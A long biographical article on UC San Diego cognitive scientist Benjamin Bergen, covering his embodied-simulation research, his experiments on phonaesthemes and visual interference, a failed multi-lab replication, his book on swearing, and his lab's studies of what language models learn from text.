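# Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientist at UC San Diego: his career and research

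## From linguistics at Berkeley to a laboratory in San Diego

Benjamin K. Bergen is a professor of cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, where he directs the Language and Cognition Lab. He studies how people get meaning from words and sentences. A linguist by training, he first became known for the view that people understand language partly by simulating what it describes, using the same brain systems they use to see, hear and act. He has written two books for general readers, one on that idea and one on swearing. Readers interested in artificial intelligence mostly know him for his later work on language models, which he and his students have studied since about 2020 with methods from the psychology of language. In 2026 he and Cameron Jones, a former student, published evidence that such models pass a standard Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a human from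 a machine by conversing in text.

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers often train it further to hold conversations. A model that learns only from text relies almost entirely on distributional statistics, the patterns of which words occur near which others. People learn those patterns too, but they also have grounding, meaning they can connect the word "cat" to cats they have seen and stroked. According to UC San Diego, Bergen studies both whether comprehension depends on a person's experience of the world and how far it depends on statistical regularities in language.

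### Education and posts

Bergen did his undergraduate and graduate work at UC Berkeley and received his doctorate in linguistics in 2001. His advisor was George Lakoff, one of the founders of cognitive linguistics. His dissertation was titled *Of Sound, Mind, and Body: Neural Explanations for Non-categorical Phonology*. Non-categorical sound patterns hold only some of the time. In a 2000 paper, he modelled one such pattern, the final consonants that French speakers sometimes pronounce and sometimes drop.

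He then took a tenure-track job at the University of Hawaii. He told The UCSD Guardian in 2016 that he spent eight years there before moving to San Diego. He has been in San Diego since 2009. UC San Diego lists him as a professor, but his biography at Edge, a website for essays by scientists, still lists him as an associate professor, his earlier rank.

### What Lakoff's school held

In the early 1960s, Lakoff himself helped bring formal logic into linguistics, hoping to join it to Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. As Lakoff describes that theory, a sentence is a string of symbols with no meaning of their own, and a grammar is a procedure for generating the permissible strings. He soon began collecting counterexamples, such as the baseball sentence "Yastrzemski doubled to left." The phrase "to left" fits a moving object, and although the sentence doesn't mention one, listeners who know what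 a double is will infer the ball. But we can't say that a groundskeeper "mowed left" to mean that he mowed left field. In *Explaining Embodied Cognition Results*, Lakoff (2012) argued that rules that ignore meaning cannot distinguish these cases.

He dates the alternative to four talks at Berkeley in the summer of 1975. Their common theme was that concepts depend on the body. "Green", for example, names something that exists only because of cones in the retina and the circuitry behind them. Words for spatial relations draw on a small set of image schemas, outline structures such as a container or a path to a goal, which also shape perception and movement. People understand abstract ideas in terms of physical experience through conceptual metaphor. For example, children feel warmth when their parents hold them affectionately, and so learn to think of affection as warmth. On this view, grammar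 consists of constructions, which pair form directly with meaning and range from word endings to idioms and whole sentence patterns.

From 1988, Lakoff and the computer scientist Jerome Feldman ran a group at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley that tried to show how neural circuits could do all this. The group theorized that people understand a sentence by running a mental simulation on the same circuits they use for perception and action.

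The year Bergen finished his doctorate, Lakoff (2001) declared victory over the older paradigm in *As advertised*, a review of an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences. His complaint that the editors had commissioned a single page on all of cognitive linguistics, in a work of 471 articles, suggests the field was less settled. Lakoff also rejected the connectionism of the 1980s, which trained neural networks on examples, because he thought it left out the rich neural structure that concepts and grammar require. Large language models descend from that connectionist work, so Bergen trained in a school that had reasons to expect little of them.

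### A grammar that a computer could run

Most accounts in cognitive linguistics were not precise enough for a working computer model. Bergen and Nancy Chang, a researcher at Berkeley and the institute, tried to supply that precision with a notation called Embodied Construction Grammar. Their *Embodied Construction Grammar in Simulation-Based Language Understanding* (2005) divides understanding into two processes. Analysis identifies the constructions in a sentence and produces a specification of the schemas they call up and how those schemas fit together. Simulation then runs the specification, using representations that underlie action and perception, and produces the inferences a listener would draw.

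Their opening example is the phrase "into Rome", as in "We drove into Rome on Tuesday." The entry for "into" combines three schemas. One relates a moving or located thing to a landmark. Another describes motion from a source along a path to a goal. The last is a container, with an interior, an exterior and a boundary. The entry then ties their slots together:

- the landmark must be a container;
- the source of the motion is the landmark's exterior;
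- the goal of the motion is the landmark's interior.

Another construction requires the spatial word to come before the place name and makes Rome the landmark. Because a city can count as a container, the pieces are compatible, and the simulation has a traveller who starts outside Rome and ends up inside it. In this notation, linking the same schemas differently gives "out of".

"Mary tossed me a drink" shows why the grammar needs constructions larger than words. The verb describes a light hand action that sends something through the air, but it doesn't require anyone to receive it. The idea of receiving comes from the sentence pattern, a verb followed by a recipient and a thing, which expresses a transfer. Analysis combines the two by making the toss the means of the transfer, so the listener infers that the speaker got the drink.

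The theory differs from ordinary dictionaries and logics in its simulation half. Linguists had often written the meaning of "cat" as CAT, or as a list of features such as "feline" and "domestic", which mostly relabels the word. Bergen and Chang, in *Embodied Construction Grammar* (2013), treated a word as a pointer to detailed knowledge of how things look, feel and move. They represented "jump" as a motor routine of checking for a stable surface and enough energy, coiling the legs, extending them suddenly and leaving the ground. The verb only has to select this routine and leave a few settings open, such as who jumps and in what direction. They also wanted every construction to have effects that an experimenter could observe in people, and ruled out any that only made the formalism tidier.

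Part of this approach came from engineering. A robot that obeys spoken commands needs motor programs that words can select and adjust. Bergen pointed out in a later handbook chapter that the same mechanism could let the robot understand a command without carrying it out. The approach was hard to scale because people had to write the constructions by hand. The analysis of Mary's five-word sentence takes six of them, and Bergen and Chang left relative clauses for further research. *Language (Re)modelling* (2020), a position paper that favours embodied approaches, grants this work intellectual merit but notes that it was not built to scale to mainstream applications. Language models, by contrast, cover a very wide range of language without hand-written meanings, but those that learn from text alone have no experience of jumping or cats.

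### The gl- in "glitter"

Bergen's other well-known early study was about phonaesthemes, the linguistic term for recurring pairings of sound and meaning. For example, many English words that begin with gl- have to do with light or vision, such as glitter, gleam, glow and glint. In a standard collection of English texts, 39 percent of the different words beginning with gl- had meanings of this kind, compared with about 1 percent of those beginning with sn-, which tend to relate to the nose and mouth (snore, sniff, snout). Phonaesthemes are awkward for theories in which complex words consist of meaningful parts, because removing gl- from "glint" leaves "-int", which means nothing.

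Earlier researchers had shown that people use phonaesthemes when they invent or interpret made-up words, but people with time to reflect might do that by consciously thinking of similar words. Bergen's *The Psychological Reality of Phonaesthemes* (2004) used priming, which leaves little time for reflection. Twenty native English speakers saw a word on a screen for 150 milliseconds. After a 300-millisecond gap, a second string of letters appeared, and they pressed a key as fast as they could to indicate whether it was a real word. If the first word speeds up recognition of the second, the two are presumably connected in the mind. Bergen used fifty pairs of real words, in five groups.

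| Relation between the two words | Example | Average response (ms) | Gain over unrelated pairs (ms) | Second words on their own, in a separate study (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonaestheme | glitter, glow | 607 | 59 | 645 |
| Meaning only | cord, rope | 643 | 23 | 631 |
| Sound and meaning, but in very few words | crony, crook | 659 | 7 | 610 |
| Sound only | druid, drip | 668 | −3 | 655 |
| Unrelated | frill, barn | 665 | – | 681 |

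Pairs like "glitter" and "glow" gained far more than 20 milliseconds, the sum of the effects of shared sound and shared meaning. Pairs like "crony" and "crook" gained almost nothing. They also share a sound and some meaning, but hardly any other English words share both with them. Bergen concluded that speakers pick up a pairing of sound and meaning when enough words have it, whether or not those words divide neatly into parts.

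A weakness of the design is that each group had different second words, and those in the phonaestheme group were easier to recognise. The table's last column shows that, even without a prime, people recognise them 36 milliseconds faster than the unrelated group's words, so the 59 milliseconds probably overstate the effect. The comparison with the "crony" and "crook" group is more reliable, because its second words were the easiest to recognise without a prime, yet people still responded to them 52 milliseconds more slowly than to the phonaestheme words. When Bergen adjusted the analysis for recognition times without a prime, the differences among the groups remained statistically significant.

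He also had to check that pairs like "glitter" and "glow" were not simply closer in meaning than the other pairs. He used latent semantic analysis, which compares the contexts in which words appear in text and scores each pair from −1 to 1. "Glitter" and "glow" score 0.27, while "barn" and "frill" score 0. The phonaestheme pairs averaged 0.23 and the meaning-only pairs 0.26, so closeness in meaning does not account for the extra speed.

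More than twenty years later, Haslett, Yao and colleagues wrote in *Incipient Constituents* (2026) that they knew of no study besides Bergen's that had directly tested phonaesthemes in the processing of familiar words. They noted that his study had used different words in different groups, and they ran larger experiments without primes. People again recognised words with phonaesthemes faster and more accurately than control words. The effects on meaning were small. In an online experiment, the gl- in "glove" slightly misled people who had to judge whether the word was related to "shine", but a laboratory version gave weaker results. Phonaesthemes seem to help people recognise a written word more than they affect how people understand it.

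### The Language and Cognition Lab

By 2016 Bergen was connecting his research to machines again. His lab was studying how automated vehicles should communicate with people on the road, and he told The UCSD Guardian that he wanted to help build "artificial agents that use and understand languages like people do". That year he also published two papers with his student Elkin Darío Gutiérrez and others that applied statistical models to word meaning. In one, they searched automatically for phonaestheme-like patterns. Work on neural language models followed from 2020 and now makes up most of the lab's output. Of the nine papers that Bergen lists for 2026, at least seven concern language models.

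A current or former member of the lab is first author on all nine papers. The last paper on the list with Bergen as first author is a 2019 study of the middle-finger gesture. The findings on AI are therefore not Bergen's alone, and five former doctoral students did much of the work.

Cameron Jones studies whether people can tell humans from AI systems, and how those systems persuade and deceive. Jones finished a doctorate in 2024, stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until 2025, and is now an assistant professor of psychology at Stony Brook University. The dissertation, *Reading Minds* (Jones, 2024), covers both the Turing test and theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. In the acknowledgements, Jones thanks Bergen for tolerating side projects for so long that they became the thesis.

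Sean Trott, who sat on Jones's dissertation committee, studies ambiguous words and what language models can reveal about human understanding. In 2017, Trott co-authored a paper on widening the coverage of Bergen's grammar with data from FrameNet, a database of word meanings. After a doctorate in 2022 and a teaching post at UC San Diego, Trott moved to Rutgers University–Newark as an assistant professor of psychology and opened the Language, Cognition, and Computation Lab there in January 2026.

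James Michaelov, now a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, studies prediction in language comprehension, especially how well language models' predictions match the N400, a brain signal that tends to be larger when a word is unexpected. Tyler Chang, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, compares how people and language models learn language, and works on how DeepMind's Gemini models handle many languages. Catherine Arnett, a researcher at EleutherAI with a doctorate in linguistics, also specialises in multilingual models. EleutherAI is a non-profit that develops and studies open language models.

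The Language and Cognition Lab has four graduate students. Sam Taylor studies decision-making in people and language models, and Aaron Cohen studies how both represent events. Zach Studdiford studies what models can reveal about human cognition and how to build more human-like models. Yoonwon Jung studies how language and culture shape concepts of emotion.

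## Two books: how people understand language, and why they swear

In *Louder Than Words* (2012), Bergen developed the simulation half of his Berkeley grammar into a theory of understanding for general readers. When a speaker mentions a new labradoodle puppy, listeners can fill in that its fur is curly without being told. According to Bergen's summary of the book, they do this by simulating the scene in their minds. Researchers call this idea the embodied simulation hypothesis, and they think most of the simulation is unconscious.

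Bergen credits the idea to the neurologist Carl Wernicke in *Embodiment, simulation and meaning*, a handbook chapter he wrote after the book. Wernicke proposed in 1874 that the concept of a bell consists of memories of how bells look, feel and sound. Such ideas lost ground from the 1950s, when researchers began to treat the mind as a computer that manipulates symbols.

The book mainly argues against that computer picture. On this view, people think in an internal code, often called Mentalese, and understand the word "dog" by retrieving the code's symbol for dogs. The symbol refers to the dogs in the world and doesn't include a person's memories of them. But symbols defined only by other symbols never connect to anything else, which is known as the symbol grounding problem. One proposed solution is that distributional statistics alone can give a symbol its meaning. In the chapter, Bergen rejected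 that solution because it makes wrong predictions about how people process language.

He also argued that because the brain already stores what dogs look like in a form its visual system can use, a second copy in Mentalese would be redundant. But he conceded that such arguments can't show how often people simulate or what simulation does for them, so he turned to experiments.

If understanding a sentence uses the visual system, the sentence should affect what people see next. In 2002, the psychologist Rolf Zwaan and colleagues found that people who had read about an egg in a pan recognised a picture of an egg out of its shell faster, while those who had read about an egg in a fridge recognised a whole egg faster. Brain scans provide similar evidence. Sentences about leg actions, for example, raise activity in the part of the cortex that controls the legs.

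### Sentences that interfere with seeing

Bergen's best-known experiment on simulation builds on a discovery from 1910. The psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to imagine an object, such as a banana, while they looked at a blank screen. Perky secretly projected a faint picture of the same object and slowly brightened it. Many participants still believed they were only imagining the banana even when the picture was bright enough for other people to see easily. Later work showed that people also miss a picture more often if they are imagining something else in the same part of their view. The usual explanation is that seeing and imagining compete for the same brain tissue.

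In *Spatial and Linguistic Aspects of Visual Imagery in Sentence Comprehension* (2007), Bergen, Lindsay and colleagues looked for the same competition when people listen to sentences. If "The mule climbed" makes listeners imagine something high up, they should be slower to recognise a real shape at the top of a screen. The researchers didn't ask listeners to imagine anything, and the shapes didn't resemble mules. A delay only at the matching location would therefore suggest that the sentence itself had occupied part of the visual system.

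Sixty-five students at the University of Hawaii took part in the first experiment. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for one second, then a sentence played through headphones, and the screen stayed blank for 200 milliseconds. A circle or a square then appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the student pressed one of two keys to identify it. After the test sentences, the shape was always at the top or bottom of the screen. After filler sentences, it could also appear elsewhere. Some filler sentences came with a question so that students had to listen for meaning.

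Each sentence had only a noun and a verb, and other students had rated the words beforehand to ensure that only the verb suggested up or down. In further experiments, the noun suggested the direction instead, the same verbs were used metaphorically, or abstract verbs of increase and decrease replaced them.

| Kind of sentence | Examples (up; down) | Extra time for top shapes after "up" sentences (ms) | Extra time for bottom shapes after "down" sentences (ms) | Statistically significant interference? |
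|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real movement | The mule climbed; The chair toppled | 61 | 25 | Yes |
| Real location | The ceiling cracked; The cellar flooded | 20 | 42 | Yes |
| Metaphorical movement | The cost climbed; The market sank | −1 | −19 | No |
| Abstract change | The figures doubled; The percentage decreased | 25 | −4 | No |

The extra time is measured against responses to shapes in the same place after sentences of the opposite direction. Sentences about real movement and real places slowed people down where the theory predicted. The word "climbed" did not interfere when it described a rising cost, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the word carries a tag meaning "up". Bergen and colleagues concluded that listeners simulate the scene that the whole sentence describes. However, in these four experiments they tested each kind of sentence separately and did not test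 whether the effects differed, so the contrast with metaphor is less secure than it looks in the table.

There were also very few sentences, five for each direction, because English has only a handful of verbs for moving up or down. Every student heard each sentence twice. When Bergen and colleagues reanalysed the first experiment using only the first hearing of each sentence, the differences pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant.

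The missing effect for metaphors was awkward for Lakoff's school, which holds that people understand quantity partly through height. An earlier study had found that abstract sentences interfere with seeing along a whole vertical or horizontal line, so Bergen and colleagues tested for that effect with 50 students at the University of Sussex, but did not find it. They suggested that imagery for metaphors might arise at a different moment. They also pointed out that people don't mistake a growing number for a rising object, so the brain must somehow handle the two differently.

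Another puzzle is that a match between sentence and picture made people faster in the egg experiment but slower in this one. Bergen attributes this to timing. A shape that appears while listeners are still working on the sentence competes with the simulation, but the simulation helps them respond to a matching picture that appears later. This is plausible, but unless researchers predict in advance whether a match will speed people up or slow them down, either result can count as evidence for simulation.

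### Talking while driving

*Louder Than Words* also suggests that simulation is one reason it is hard to drive while talking on a phone. Drivers show signs of distraction even with hands-free phones, which leave their eyes and hands available. One explanation is that any conversation uses up attention. *The Crosstalk Hypothesis* (2013), by Bergen, Medeiros-Ward and colleagues, compared this with a more specific possibility, that talk about visible things or physical actions might occupy the systems a driver needs for seeing and steering.

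They put students in a simulator with the controls of a Ford Crown Victoria and told them to follow another car along a motorway at a distance of 40 metres. Over the car's speakers the students heard statements of three kinds and judged whether each was true:

- about actions, such as "To open a jar, you turn the lid counterclockwise";
- about visible things, such as "The letters on a stop sign are white";
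- about abstract matters, such as "The capital of North Dakota is Bismarck".

In a control condition, a voice told drivers to say "true" or "false". Each condition had 32 sentences, and the car in front braked half a second before the end of each one. The researchers measured how long drivers took to brake and their average distance from the car in front. Distraction tends to increase both. The distance grows because distracted drivers still slow down when they see brake lights but are slow to speed up again.

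The researchers analyzed data from 93 of the 145 students, excluding 44 who got too many statements wrong and eight who couldn't finish, often because of motion sickness. All three kinds of statement delayed braking compared with the control condition, with no significant difference among them. But drivers followed at a greater distance during visual statements than during abstract statements or the control condition, though by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They also tended to fall back during statements about actions, but this effect was weaker and not significant in the main analysis.

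Bergen and colleagues took this as support for both explanations. Braking is a quick reaction, but keeping a set distance requires holding a target in visual memory and planning corrections, and simulation might interfere only with those more complex processes. The researchers also acknowledged that drivers with their hands on the wheel may have been suppressing an urge to gesture, or may have left a bigger gap on purpose because the task felt demanding.

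The delay in braking was about the same whatever the statements were about, which is weak support for the book's account of phone calls. Drivers stayed closer to the car ahead when the statements were abstract, so abstract talk looked the most dangerous, which the researchers had not expected.

### Sentences that nobody can picture

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in *Embodied Simulation as a Theory of Language*. He found it clear and entertaining and the research important, but argued that simulation can't explain much of ordinary language. He took Bergen to be claiming that comprehension consists "largely or entirely" of simulation, and answered with pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but call up the same picture. Someone who knows neither Ukrainian nor Czech would imagine Maria speaking either one in the same way. "Joe arrived a week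 ago" calls up the same picture as "Joe arrived a month ago", as do "I should call my aunt" and "I might call my aunt".

Davis also thought the book was unfair to its opponents. The book presents a Mentalese symbol for dogs as unconnected to anyone's memories of dogs, but he argued that a symbolic theory can easily link the symbol to smells, images and hopes for a puppy. He added that much of what a speaker means by "dog" must be knowledge the listener shares, because the listener has no access to the speaker's memories.

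In his handbook chapter, Bergen takes a more modest position than the one Davis attacked. He describes simulation as one tool among several, neither necessary nor sufficient for all meaning, and gives examples that are hard to explain by simulation alone. A safe beach may be one where swimmers are in no danger or one that is in no danger of erosion, and no single set of sensations fits both uses of "safe". Listeners also need grammar, context and a sense of which interpretations are likely.

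Bergen described two proposals for how people understand abstract words. One is that they use metaphor, and the other is that they simulate situations in which the concept applies. "Truth", for example, might call up the experience of believing something and then seeing that it is so. Neither proposal easily explains Davis's pairs. A listener might picture a calendar to tell a week from a month, but would already have to know what the two words mean to picture the right length of time.

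### Whether understanding needs simulation

Even when people can picture what a sentence describes, simulation might be a by-product of understanding it. The neuropsychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that people could work out meaning with abstract symbols, and that activity then spreads to the connected systems for seeing and moving. Bergen's later handbook chapter *Embodiment* compares this to a dinner bell that makes people salivate. The word "jump" might just as automatically set off traces of jumping that don't help anyone understand the word.

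As Bergen and his co-authors said at the time, the interference in their 2007 experiment showed that simulation was automatic, but not that understanding required it. In *Embodiment*, Bergen wrote that the question of what simulation does "remains unanswered". The possibilities he listed include that it does nothing and that it helps readers make inferences. For example, a reader who learns that Tristan spent all night at the pub and has a headache might simulate the evening to decide whether the drink or the noise caused the headache.

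To find out, researchers need to disable a system and see whether understanding suffers. Bergen described several attempts. People with damage to brain areas that control movement tend to have trouble with verbs, and magnetic pulses applied to motor areas interfere with producing verbs but not nouns. This evidence is indirect, because verbs and nouns differ in grammar as well as in how often they describe actions. In another study, people moved 600 beans by hand, towards or away from themselves, to tire the brain circuits for that movement. They were then slower to judge sentences about motion in the same direction. This is a more direct test of the theory, although judging a sentence more slowly is very different from failing to understand it.

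### A famous effect that 18 laboratories could not find

The best-known evidence that understanding involves the motor system was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Their participants read sentences such as "Art handed you the pen", which describes movement towards the reader, or "You handed Art the pen", which describes movement away. To indicate that a sentence made sense, they moved a hand towards or away from their body. They responded faster when the hand movement matched the direction in the sentence. In one experiment with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9 percent of the average response time. Bergen cited the finding in both handbook chapters.

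Other researchers then had trouble repeating the result. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger test, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. Kaschak, Glenberg, Zwaan, Bergen and Bergen's student Sean Trott all co-wrote the paper, so several people with a stake in the theory helped to test it.

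Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and analysed data from 1,278 of them. Twelve tested native English speakers, and six tested fluent non-native speakers. Participants held down a key while a sentence played, and the colour of a square on the screen indicated which way to move if the sentence made sense. The researchers mainly measured how soon participants lifted their finger. Before the experiment, they had decided to treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible.

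None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the overall estimate was essentially zero. The native speakers took about 1,935 milliseconds on average whether or not the directions matched. The margin of error was roughly half a percent either way, which rules out an effect close to the original 9 percent.

Morey and colleagues concluded that the result weakens the published case for embodied cognition but does not deal it a "critical blow". They had tested one version of one task. Their test did not cover experiments with other kinds of movement, such as turning the hand, or experiments on vision, including Bergen's own. Brain scans also still show motor activity during language processing.

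The loss matters more than that list suggests. By Bergen's own account, scans can't show whether the brain activity contributes to understanding, so the surviving imaging evidence doesn't answer Mahon and Caramazza's objection. Morey and colleagues also warned that experiments with few sentences are prone to unreliable results, and the 2007 study had only five for each direction. The book's case that language engages the senses is still reasonable, but its case that people need this engagement to understand language was weak in 2012 and is somewhat weaker now.

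Researchers still study the hypothesis. In *Embodied Semantics*, Casasanto (2022) reviewed evidence for it and the remaining challenges. Bergen has also kept working on it, mostly on the visual side. In 2025 he co-authored a paper reporting that people who read in a second language store the implied shapes of objects in memory.

### *What the F*

In his second book for general readers, *What the F* (2016), Bergen uses swearing as evidence about language and the brain. His description of the book begins by contrasting how much people swear with how hard they try to stop swearing on television, in books and by children. He considers swearing useful because it can be funny, cathartic or arousing. He told The UCSD Guardian that he had no "particular prescriptions about how people should behave". In 2016 he was teaching a course called Uncensored Introduction to Language.

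Some stroke patients who can otherwise hardly speak still shout "Goddamn!" when they get upset. This is the same kind of evidence as the studies of brain damage and verbs. If a stroke can severely impair ordinary speech but spare swearing, the two probably depend on partly different brain systems. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a very familiar outburst may be easier to produce than a new sentence.

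Other examples concern what makes a word offensive. "Crap" is vulgar and "poo" is childish, though both refer to the same thing, so meaning alone can't explain the difference. "Cock" once meant only a rooster, so a harmless word can become rude. Customs differ between languages too. Bergen reports that the first word Samoan children say is the Samoan for "eat shit", rather than "mommy". He also asks whether slurs cause harm by making people who hear them treat others differently.

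Bergen also asks in the book why people raise a middle finger to insult someone. He returned to the gesture in a 2019 paper in the journal *PLOS ONE*, on whether it still calls to mind what it originally depicted, now that Americans know it as a conventional insult. He had raised the same question about metaphor in *Embodiment*. When English speakers say "see" to mean "understand", they may still be drawing on vision, or the connection may have mattered only when people first used the word that way.

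*What the F* brought Bergen a much wider audience. *Science*, *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* all reviewed it. He later wrote opinion pieces for the *Los Angeles Times*, including one on politicians who swear strategically, and in 2021 he appeared in the Netflix series *History of Swear Words*.

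## What language models learn from text alone

Language models gave researchers a detailed way to test Bergen's doubts that words can get their meaning from distributional statistics alone. A model trained only on text has no experience of towels or wet feet, so anything it gets right about them must come from patterns among words. If it responds to a sentence as people do, people could in principle have learned that response from language too. If it doesn't, people probably rely on something else, possibly experience of the world.

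Bergen's lab at UC San Diego was studying what can be learned from text well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to the lab's publication list. One of the two 2016 papers with Gutiérrez used word statistics to model literal and metaphorical senses. In 2020, James Michaelov and Bergen published the lab's first paper on predicting brain responses, *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* Papers on word learning, ambiguous words and the uses of objects followed in 2021 and 2022.

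### Text statistics as a baseline

Most of these studies use surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

Suppose a model is predicting the next word in a story where a man with wet feet "dried his feet with his". A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves. If the model gives "shirt" a probability of 1 in 64, the word's surprisal is 6 bits. If it gives "glasses" a probability of 1 in 1,024, the surprisal is 10 bits.

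In *Reading Minds*, Jones describes how to use a language model's probabilities as a baseline. Experimenters usually check that their sentences don't differ in word length or frequency, but they rarely check whether one kind of sentence is more likely in English. To account for this, they can first predict people's responses from the model's probabilities alone, then add whatever the experiment varied, such as whether an object suits a task. If this improves the predictions, people are responding to something the probabilities don't capture.

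Neither outcome is decisive. If the probabilities fully explain people's responses, people may still produce those responses in a different way, because writers know about objects and minds, and a model can learn some of that knowledge from their text. If the probabilities fall short, a larger model might do better. GPT-3, the OpenAI model in several of these studies, also learned from more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard. Its successes are therefore better evidence of what text contains than of what a child could learn from it.

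### Drying your feet with a shirt

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for someone. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. In 2000, Arthur Glenberg, who later co-discovered the action-sentence compatibility effect, and a colleague used affordances to argue that word statistics can't explain understanding. They wrote three versions of each of 18 scenarios. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses, depending on the version. People found the shirt much more sensible than the glasses, but latent semantic analysis, the method Bergen used to compare "glitter" with "glow", rated the two as equally unrelated to the rest of the story.

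Jones, Chang and colleagues repeated the test with three neural models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (2022). BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between objects like the shirt and objects like the glasses. The much larger GPT-3 gave higher surprisal to the unsuitable objects. The 2000 result had therefore depended partly on the weak models of the time.

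The researchers then asked students to rate the scenarios from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible), and analysed ratings from 123 students. Whether the object suited the task explained 34 percent of the variation in ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 percent. Suitability still improved predictions of the ratings after the researchers accounted for surprisal. The students also rated the towel as more sensible than the shirt, but GPT-3's surprisal did not reliably differ between the two.

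Simulation would explain the gap, because people can imagine rubbing wet feet with a shirt. But Jones and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 might also lack innate concepts or a capacity for deliberate reasoning. A 2012 study by other researchers provided better evidence that perception matters. They added people's ratings of perceptual features to a distributional model, which then ranked the towel, shirt and glasses in the same order as people did.

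Images are another way to supply what text leaves out. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) examines models trained on both images and text. Such models can connect "towel" with how towels look, but not with how it feels to use one. Text-only models have improved greatly since GPT-3, but Bergen and his colleagues reported in 2025 that models without further training still can't reliably tell impossible events from improbable ones.

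### Where Sean will look for his book

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others are thinking. Psychologists disagree about how much of it is innate and how much children learn, perhaps partly from hearing words like "know" and "think". The classic test of the ability is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something the reader knows is false.

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the same written stories to GPT-3 and to people. In one story, Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and wants to read, and the story stops at "Sean goes to get the book from the". The right answer is "box", because Sean doesn't know Anna moved the book. In a matching version, he watches her move it before he leaves, so the right answer is "basket".

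The researchers wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each. They mentioned both places equally often in every version and varied which place came first and which came last, so a model that just repeated the most recent or most frequent place would do no better than chance. GPT-3 gave the right place the higher probability 74.5 percent of the time, while people chose it 82.7 percent of the time. Whether Sean had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after the researchers accounted for GPT-3's probabilities.

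GPT-3's predictions also shifted towards the old location when the last sentence began "Sean thinks the book is in the", whether or not Sean had seen the move. The model had picked up this pattern from English, in which writers apparently tend to say that someone "thinks" something when the belief is false.

The human lead over GPT-3 is less certain than it looks because it depends on which participants are counted. As planned, the researchers excluded 513 of the 1,156 participants for failing at least one of two questions about where the book really was. If they had excluded only people who named neither place, human accuracy would have been 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3's. The excluded people mostly seem to have been inattentive, so the higher figure, which leaves them out, is probably fairer.

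The 74.5 percent score for GPT-3 also overstates what the model learned from text alone, because the version tested had received extra training in following instructions. When the researchers let the models produce their own next word, this version scored 73.4 percent, but the largest version trained only to predict text scored 60.4 percent. The 60.4 percent score is the better estimate, and it is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

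Trott and colleagues described several interpretations of the result without endorsing any. Some psychologists conclude from such tests that infants and apes can represent beliefs, and by the same standard GPT-3 can too, though less well than people. Anyone who thinks that a system without a body or a social life can't reason about beliefs must conclude that the test is flawed, or at least that it works only for people. Trott and colleagues recommended giving models many different tests, since one shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them. Jones later compared GPT-3 with people on six tests, including tests of indirect requests and of beliefs about other people's beliefs. People did better than GPT-3 on all but one, a test of how readers understand the characters in a piece of fiction.

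### A jam label on a transparent container

Psychologists have written about false-belief stories for decades, so a model's training text probably includes many of them with their answers. A model might pass these tests by reproducing those answers, so Trott and colleagues wrote new stories. However, a model could still have learned the general pattern that a character who was out of the room when an object was moved names its old location.

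In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to a story could easily lead language models to make mistakes. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted, so she presumably loves jam. GPT-4 had solved stories of this kind about 90 percent of the time. Ullman made the container transparent, so Anna can see the ice cream and must love that instead. GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95 percent.

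In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024, published 2025), Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones looked for the step at which the models went wrong. They took 14 stories with transparent containers and added a few words at a time, each addition spelling out something a reader would normally infer. They ran each version of each story 20 times.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct (%) | GPT-4 correct (%) |
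|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| It is "see-through" | 19 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She instead recognises what the label says | – | 27 |
| She instead visualises what is inside | – | 56 |

Explaining what "transparent" means did not help. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. An extra sentence of the same length about the label helped much less, so the improvement didn't come just from adding words. The successful versions were no more similar to the familiar stories than the failed ones, so memory is an unlikely explanation. Pi and colleagues concluded that the models were doing more than matching patterns but had a less robust theory of mind than people.

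The added sentence nearly gives the answer away, though. The study shows most clearly that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks into a transparent container knows what is in it, an inference that is itself part of theory of mind. People may not be a perfect standard either, since they also did relatively badly on the transparent version in a 2024 study that Pi and colleagues cite.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method of changing one inference at a time is still useful. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports similarly mixed results for GPT-4, which solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do but failed on some reworded versions.

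### Brain responses and reading times

People give judgments and answers after they finish reading. The N400, a brain signal that tends to grow when a word is unexpected, lets researchers measure a response while people are still reading. Electrodes on the scalp detect it as a negative change in voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

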